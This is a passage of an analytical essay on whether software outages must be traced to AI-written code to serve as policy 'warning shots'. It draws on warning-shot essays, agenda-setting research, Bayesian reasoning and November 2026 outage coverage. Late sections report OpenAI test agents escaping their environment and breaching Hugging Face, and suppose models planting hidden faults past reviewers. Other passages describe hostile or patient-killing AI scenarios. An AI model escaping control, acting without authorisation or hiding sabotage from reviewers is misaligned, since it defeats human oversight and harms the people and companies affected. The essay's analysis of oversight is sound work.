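Software fails far more often than aircraft crash, so any such board could investigate only a small selection of outages. This would seriously limit its use for statistics, but a few thorough investigations could still reveal how AI-written faults get past review. Companies would also resist handing over source code and private conversations with models. But aircraft manufacturers have trade secrets too, and investigators can publish the cause of a failure without revealing the design.

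The effect on engineers is harder to predict. Engineers who expect a subpoena may write less down, which would make internal postmortems less informative than they are now. Protection from lawsuits would reduce this risk but not remove it, because engineers also worry about what their colleagues think. Slow investigations are also a problem. A major air accident investigation often takes a year or more, and an AI company may replace the model that wrote the faulty code in that time.

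A board limited to AI incidents also could not begin an investigation until somebody suspected that AI was involved. In Aoife's case, the first reports would describe an ordinary database failure on the night the clocks went back. A board could avoid this problem by choosing its cases by the size of the outage and asking in each one who or what wrote the faulty code.

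## Must an accident be traced to AI to serve as a warning?

Accident investigators publish causes so that other people can avoid the same accident. Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that a well-understood accident could also persuade governments to prevent a much larger disaster, in which future AI systems far more capable than people escape human control and kill everyone. Such an accident would be a warning shot, meaning one serious and clear enough to change what people believe or do about a larger danger before it arrives. An outage can be serious without being clear, because people may never find out whether AI had any part in it.

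### The hope and its critics

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the blogger titotal (2024), argues that warning shots are likely because AI systems will vary in quality and the worst ones will fail first. In a toy simulation, a thousand hostile AI systems each guess how many years they need to prepare an attack on humanity. The right answer is ten years, and the guesses have a standard deviation of two years, so most are close. The most overconfident system attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years, far from ready. People defeat it and learn of the danger. With only ten hostile systems, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too early. These figures aren't meant as predictions, and titotal accepts that the argument fails if AI improves so suddenly that no weaker system has time to try.

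The AI need not be hostile for an accident to serve as a warning. titotal imagines a military drone that mistakes paintball players for soldiers and bombs them. The manufacturer might call this a glitch, but titotal doubts that the press or the public would care about the difference. The essay cites two precedents: the attacks of 11 September 2001, which changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl disaster, which helped to hold back nuclear power. In both cases, people knew the cause within days, whereas the cause of an outage might never become that clear if it was a line of AI-written code.

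In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares argued from the response to COVID-19 that an AI disaster probably wouldn't lead governments to do much. In early 2021 he had urged people who worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. One obvious goal was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments came nowhere near a ban, even though few researchers do this work and little money depends on it. Soares expected even less action after an AI disaster, because AI has enormous commercial interests behind it. Readers replied that governments have sometimes managed harder things, such as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, and that one failure isn't strong evidence.

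COVID is also an awkward test because its origin is disputed. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, argues that the dispute should not have mattered, because even a remote chance that research had killed millions of people was reason enough to ban the riskiest kind. That is a fair criticism of governments, but it doesn't show that they would have done as little if investigators had proved a laboratory leak.

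Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how a disaster could fail to become a warning. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. In her scenario, an AI system that controls hospital equipment decides that intensive-care patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, and another blames a "bad firmware update" based on an IT worker's best guess. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Elmore thinks a warning shot works only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

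In her scenario, the AI acts on a purpose of its own and people mistake this for an equipment failure. They would be even more likely to overlook AI's role when AI-written code fails, because that is an actual equipment failure.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out eight conditions for a disaster to work as a warning, though it also advises against waiting for one. The event has to happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. It has to be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must see AI as the cause and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready. "It is not critical that AI was actually responsible," according to the essay, as long as people find AI's part difficult to deny.

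### Focusing events and causal stories

A reader of Elmore's essay pointed out that political scientists already study such events, and recommended *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, a 1998 paper by Thomas Birkland. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. He compared disasters such as earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect on politics depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use them. Earthquakes, for example, had a community of scientists and engineers pressing for better preparation, while hurricanes had much less of one. Groups that benefit from existing policy also organise to keep the event from becoming an argument for change.

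A nationwide outage is sudden and harmful, and everyone learns of it at once. But such outages may not stay rare, and people could come to accept them as normal. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is planning what to do after an AI warning shot, and recommends preparing for ambiguous ones in particular.

Deborah Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) argues that people treat a bad situation as a political problem only once they believe that human action caused it and could change it. If they regard it as an accident or as fate, they have nobody to hold responsible and nothing to regulate. Political opponents therefore fight over the cause. Those who want new rules try to show that somebody's choices led to the harm, even if nobody intended it, while those who would have to pay for the rules call it an accident.

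An investigator who can't show that a model wrote the code can't support the explanation that the company let a model rewrite payment code that nobody had time to read. That explanation traces the failure to a choice and suggests what the company should do differently, whereas saying that software sometimes fails treats it as an accident.

Stone also observes that complicated explanations do badly in politics because they offer no single place to intervene. This is a problem for reviewers who follow Cook, the physician who rejects the idea of a root cause. A list of six contributing factors may be the most accurate account of an outage, but it is politically weak. Anyone who wants quick action has a reason to pick one factor, whether AI or something else, and ignore the rest.

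Stone's argument is about which explanation people accept, and that explanation may be false. To learn how to prevent the next outage, people need to know what actually caused this one.

### What a traced accident teaches

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and led to the cancellation of about 3,000 flights. Two months later, a House subcommittee questioned CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Press CrowdStrike on July Failure, AI Dangers During House Hearing*. Meyers said a configuration file contained an extra input for which the software had no defined action. The lawmakers knew which company to summon and what had gone wrong, so they could ask about its testing and compensation for its customers. Germany's federal cybersecurity office found that 10% of the affected organisations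 in Germany were dropping their security vendors' products.

Tracing the fault to a company and its way of releasing updates was enough for customers and lawmakers to learn something useful. They didn't need to know who or what had typed the extra input. Tracing a fault to AI matters when the lesson is about AI itself, such as how many lines of code a reviewer can check in a day when a model writes most of them.

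If Anyone Builds It contrasts AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, worn silver-plated wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials had made it worse. NASA could then change the spacecraft. According to the site, AI companies can't do the same when a model misbehaves because nobody can trace the behaviour to its source inside the model, so they retrain the model until it misbehaves less often.

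That limits what people can learn from attribution. But a company can change how a model works without understanding why it made a mistake, as the company behind sketch.dev did when it let its model copy and paste.

### How much evidence one outage provides

An outage can also change what people believe about how dangerous AI-written code is. Suppose AI-written code causes 60% of major outages under one hypothesis and 20% under another. For simplicity, both predict the same number of major outages a year. Someone who considers the hypotheses equally likely then hears of one more outage.

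If investigators prove that AI-written code caused the outage, the observer should raise her probability for the first hypothesis from 50% to 75%, because that finding is three times as likely under the first hypothesis (60%) as under the second (20%). If she learns only that an outage happened, her probability should stay at 50%, because outages are equally likely under both hypotheses.

Now suppose she has to rely on a label, such as a newspaper's statement that AI was or wasn't to blame, and that such labels are right 80% of the time. Under the first hypothesis, the label "AI" appears in 80% of the 60% of cases that AI-written code caused and, wrongly, in 20% of the other 40%:

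0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

Under the second hypothesis, the sum is:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The ratio is now 0.56 to 0.32, or 1.75 to 1, so the observer should raise the probability of the first hypothesis to only about 64%.

| What the observer learns | Chance if AI causes 60% | Chance if AI causes 20% | Which hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that AI-written code caused it | 60% | 20% | First, 3 to 1 |
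| Proof that something else caused it | 40% | 80% | Second, 2 to 1 |
| Only that an outage happened | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| The label "AI", right 80% of the time | 56% | 32% | First, 1.75 to 1 |
| The label "not AI", right 80% of the time | 44% | 68% | Second, about 1.5 to 1 |

Two outages independently labeled "AI" provide about as much evidence as one proven case, because each label counts as a factor of 1.75, and 1.75 × 1.75 is about 3.1. An outage without a label counts as a factor of 1, so a hundred of them provide no more evidence than one.

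The example depends on both hypotheses predicting the same number of outages. If the first predicted 12 a year and the second predicted 8, the yearly count would be evidence even if nobody traced a single failure. The count would still be hard to interpret, because outages can also increase when companies make more changes or neglect old equipment.

It also matters why an outage has no known cause. Suppose investigators can prove AI's part in only a quarter of the outages that AI-written code causes, and never attribute an outage to AI wrongly. They would then lack such proof for 85% of outages under the first hypothesis and 95% under the second. The lack of proof in a given outage would therefore favour the second hypothesis by only about 1.1 to 1, far too little to prove that AI-written code didn't cause it.

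### Forecasts that nobody can resolve

Forecasters have a similar problem when they predict AI accidents. They assign a probability to a precisely worded question, and a judge later decides whether the answer was yes or no. An invented example shows the difficulty: "Will AI-written code cause an outage that affects at least ten million people before the end of 2027?"

Microsoft's November outage was easily large enough to serve as a warning, but Microsoft has not clearly said whether a model wrote the faulty fix from July. The criteria would have to specify how the judge should decide such a case. If they required proof, the answer would be no, even if a model did write the fix. If they required the company to admit it, forecasters would partly be predicting whether the company would be honest. If a credible press report were enough, the judge might have answered yes about Amazon's outages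 in March, based on claims that Amazon denied.

Counting every unproven case as a no also rewards the wrong forecasters. Suppose ten such questions cover ten different outages, and AI-written code caused four of them but the judge can confirm only one. One forecaster gives each question a 40% chance of a yes, and another gives each 10%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so a lower score is better. The first forecaster was right about how often AI was the cause, but she scores 0.18 and the second scores 0.09. If the judge had known the truth, the first would have scored 0.24 and the second 0.33.

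*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. A survey could establish whether that has happened, even if the cause of the accident remained in dispute. But the survey would measure policymakers' opinions, and they might be reacting to an accident in which AI played no part.

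### What people blamed in November 2026

The strongest reason to think an accident need not be traced to AI to serve as a warning is that people may blame AI anyway. In November 2026, Microsoft's email failed on a Thursday, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded departing flights nationwide the next day, and several large banks had problems the following Monday. According to Entrepreneur, social media users quickly blamed the outages on cyberattacks and rogue AI.

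Officials answered within days, but their explanations differed. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) reports that on the Monday, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Fox News that he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. The government's cybersecurity agency had told him that the incidents were unrelated. He then passed on a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry that programs able to write code and repair themselves might be overwhelming older systems. This came close to blaming AI-written code, but Mullin named no program and gave no evidence that one had caused any of the outages.

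A congressman asked Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whether five outages in one week were a coincidence. Clayton said his gut feeling was that they were a coincidence, according to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*.

In private, however, bank chief executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had told Congress that patches for flaws found by AI were responsible, according to a Washington Sun report cited by Forlini. Senator Mark Warner gave the same explanation in public. He compared the flaws to leaks in pipes, and said that an organisation used to finding one leak a month might now find 100 in a day. Engineers would normally test each patch before putting a system back into service, but they were overwhelmed. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

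The explanation then spread to outages it did not fit. Head Topics' *Wall Street and NSA Reveal Tech Outages Caused by Rapid AI-Patched Security*, an aggregator's summary of the private briefings, also links the FAA's failure to the patches. But Warner told WTVR the failure came from physical work on the agency's fibre-optic lines. Head Topics itself reports that the FAA's investigators mainly blamed a faulty router, and that the agency stopped installing new routers.

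Warner also used the outages to argue for regulation, calling on Congress to pass an AI bill he had introduced in the summer. WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026) reports that he also wanted to require companies to disclose AI-related risks, and that he thought a system of rules would have allowed somebody to warn the public. Nobody had shown that AI wrote a faulty line, but Warner still used the outages to promote a bill he had already introduced, much as Birkland's work would predict. This supports the view that proof is unnecessary, at least for getting attention.

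But the outages became a warning about patching. Warner expected more outages for a while and safer systems in the end. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance made a similar point to Forlini, comparing the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. Someone who accepts this comparison will want engineers to keep using AI to find flaws and to test the patches better. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* anticipates that people may react to an accident this way, by strengthening their defences rather than restraining AI. The patching explanation also gives a company no reason to change how it uses coding agents.

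Other observers took different lessons from the same week. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was reassured that there was no sign of an attack but worried about old, vulnerable software in critical systems, according to the Russian article *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026). Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, suspect technical debt, the buildup of shortcuts in code that nobody went back to fix. They think companies have pushed for speed and lost the engineers who understood the old systems. They accept that AI-written code may have failed too, but consider it "unlikely we would ever find out", because companies want to defend their investments in AI. They want Congress to investigate the FAA's failure, since the public can demand answers from a federal agency. Breck-McKye (2026), in *Software is breaking down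 at a systemic level*, also notes that companies like Microsoft don't reveal whether they built their broken systems with AI.

| Explanation | Who offered it | What it would lead people to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack or rogue AI | People on social media | Strengthen defences or restrict AI agents |
| Hurried patches | Warner and, in private, bank executives and the NSA | Test patches better and warn the public |
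| Self-repairing programs | Mullin's unnamed contact | Slow such programs down |
| Technical debt | Hanna and Muldowney | Hire engineers and repair old systems |
| Coincidence | Clayton | Repair each system separately |

Woodruff warns about AI-written code while conceding that nobody can point to a November outage it caused, and he believes Microsoft's denial. He argues that careful people wrote and reviewed the code in the old way and it still failed, so companies should worry about adding far more code that nobody has time to read. An accident can therefore be a warning about AI by analogy. The argument is reasonable if people did write the July fix. But it is unlikely to persuade people who think models write better code than humans, because they can see the same outage as a reason to use AI more.

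### When the blame is wrong

False blame can produce a strong response aimed at the wrong target. If Congress had restricted AI agents because of the FAA's failure, the faulty router would still have been there. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the September 2001 attacks, which some US officials used as an excuse to overthrow the government of Iraq, a country largely unconnected with them. Those officials had already wanted to do so. The site suggests that politicians might one day use a minor AI accident in the same way to ban superhuman AI. People who favour such a ban might welcome that, but the precedent shows that an event's real cause may have little influence on the response.

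Wrong blame can also make later warnings less credible. If commentators in the earlier example still blame AI for 80% of the outages it causes but now also blame it for 60% of the others, they will blame AI for 72% of all outages under the first hypothesis and 64% under the second. The ratio falls from 1.75 to about 1.1, so a sensible reader learns almost nothing about which hypothesis is true when a commentator blames AI. She will be right to discount such claims, but she will also discount the ones that are true.

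Elmore expects people to worry less each time they hear that AI may have caused a disaster. The November rumours could have had this effect, since officials soon contradicted people who blamed rogue AI. Measuring it would require asking the same people about AI before and after the outages. A false denial would have the opposite effect. If records later showed that a model had written the July fix, many people would distrust the next company that said AI was not involved, even if it was telling the truth.

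### Can companies learn in private?

A company can learn from an outage without persuading the public of its cause. If its engineers have the saved session, they can find out what the model did and change how they use it without telling anyone. They may investigate more honestly if they know that no reporter or lawyer will read the result. For a fault specific to one team's tools, learning privately may be enough.

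Learning from accidents without tracing them to AI works less well for rare faults that many companies share. Suppose 50 companies use the same coding agent, and each has one serious outage every three years because the agent mishandles clock changes. Each company sees a single odd failure and fixes it. Together they have about 17 such outages a year, an obvious pattern to anyone who could see them all. The agent's maker could correct the problem for all 50, but only if the companies recognised the agent's part and reported it.

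Aviation investigators publish their findings partly so that airlines can learn from competitors' crashes. *If Anyone Builds It* credits detailed crash investigations with keeping fatal accidents below one in every 20 million flight hours. A software company usually can't learn from a competitor's failure if the competitor keeps the postmortem secret.

Lawmakers deciding whether to regulate AI-written code need to know how often it fails across many companies, and they can't find that out if each company keeps its findings private. The companies with the best evidence may also be the ones that sell the tools.

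### Is a coding fault evidence of a greater danger?

People who fear that AI will escape human control are mainly concerned about systems that pursue their own aims. A model that omits a check for zero or writes "continue" instead of "break" is not doing that. Even an outage traced perfectly to AI-generated code could therefore be a warning only about careless programming.

If Anyone Builds It goes further and argues that clear AI disasters will almost necessarily come from fairly weak systems, since a superhuman one would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to respond. AI companies might then say that the system failed because it wasn't intelligent enough and that the answer is a better one. With coding faults, they may often be right. If the next model makes half as many mistakes, the company has solved much of the problem, but it has also built a more capable model, which is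 what If Anyone Builds It warns against.

This objection is largely correct about AI systems' aims, since a coding fault is almost no evidence of what a future system might try to do. It is better evidence about human oversight. If reviewers approve AI-written code without understanding it, and their company can't tell afterwards which parts a model wrote, they would probably also miss a fault that a model had planted deliberately. A planted fault might be even harder to find, because the model would try to hide it. An outage traced to AI-written code can reveal that weakness in oversight even when the fault was only a mistake.

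Policymakers who want early evidence of AI escaping control could look for it more directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes a framework for tracking signs of this danger and reporting them to policymakers. The institute expects control to be lost gradually and then suddenly, rather than in a single event. Specialists using such a framework would not need a frightening accident to alert them, but they would still need to know what each AI system had done.

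### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside reviewers used the extensive records the agents left to reconstruct what the agents did and how they worked together. The reviewers could describe AI's part in detail without guessing from the style of code or relying only on a company's denial. Nobody outside Amazon or Microsoft has been able to do the same for those companies' outages.

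The breach also differs from a coding fault in ways unrelated to record-keeping. The agents caused the harm directly while they were running, so reviewers didn't have to trace a failure back to a line of code written months earlier. OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test, whereas the evidence about a coding fault is often split between two companies. Comparing the AI with a person is also easier, because engineers often forget to check for zero but would be very unlikely to attack an outside company while taking the same test.

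The breach was also much closer to what people fear from advanced AI, because the agents took actions that nobody had authorised. Senator Markey proposed an investigation board in response to breaches of this kind. A division by zero in a delivery schedule would have been less alarming even with better records, so the breach can't show how much the records alone contributed to that response.
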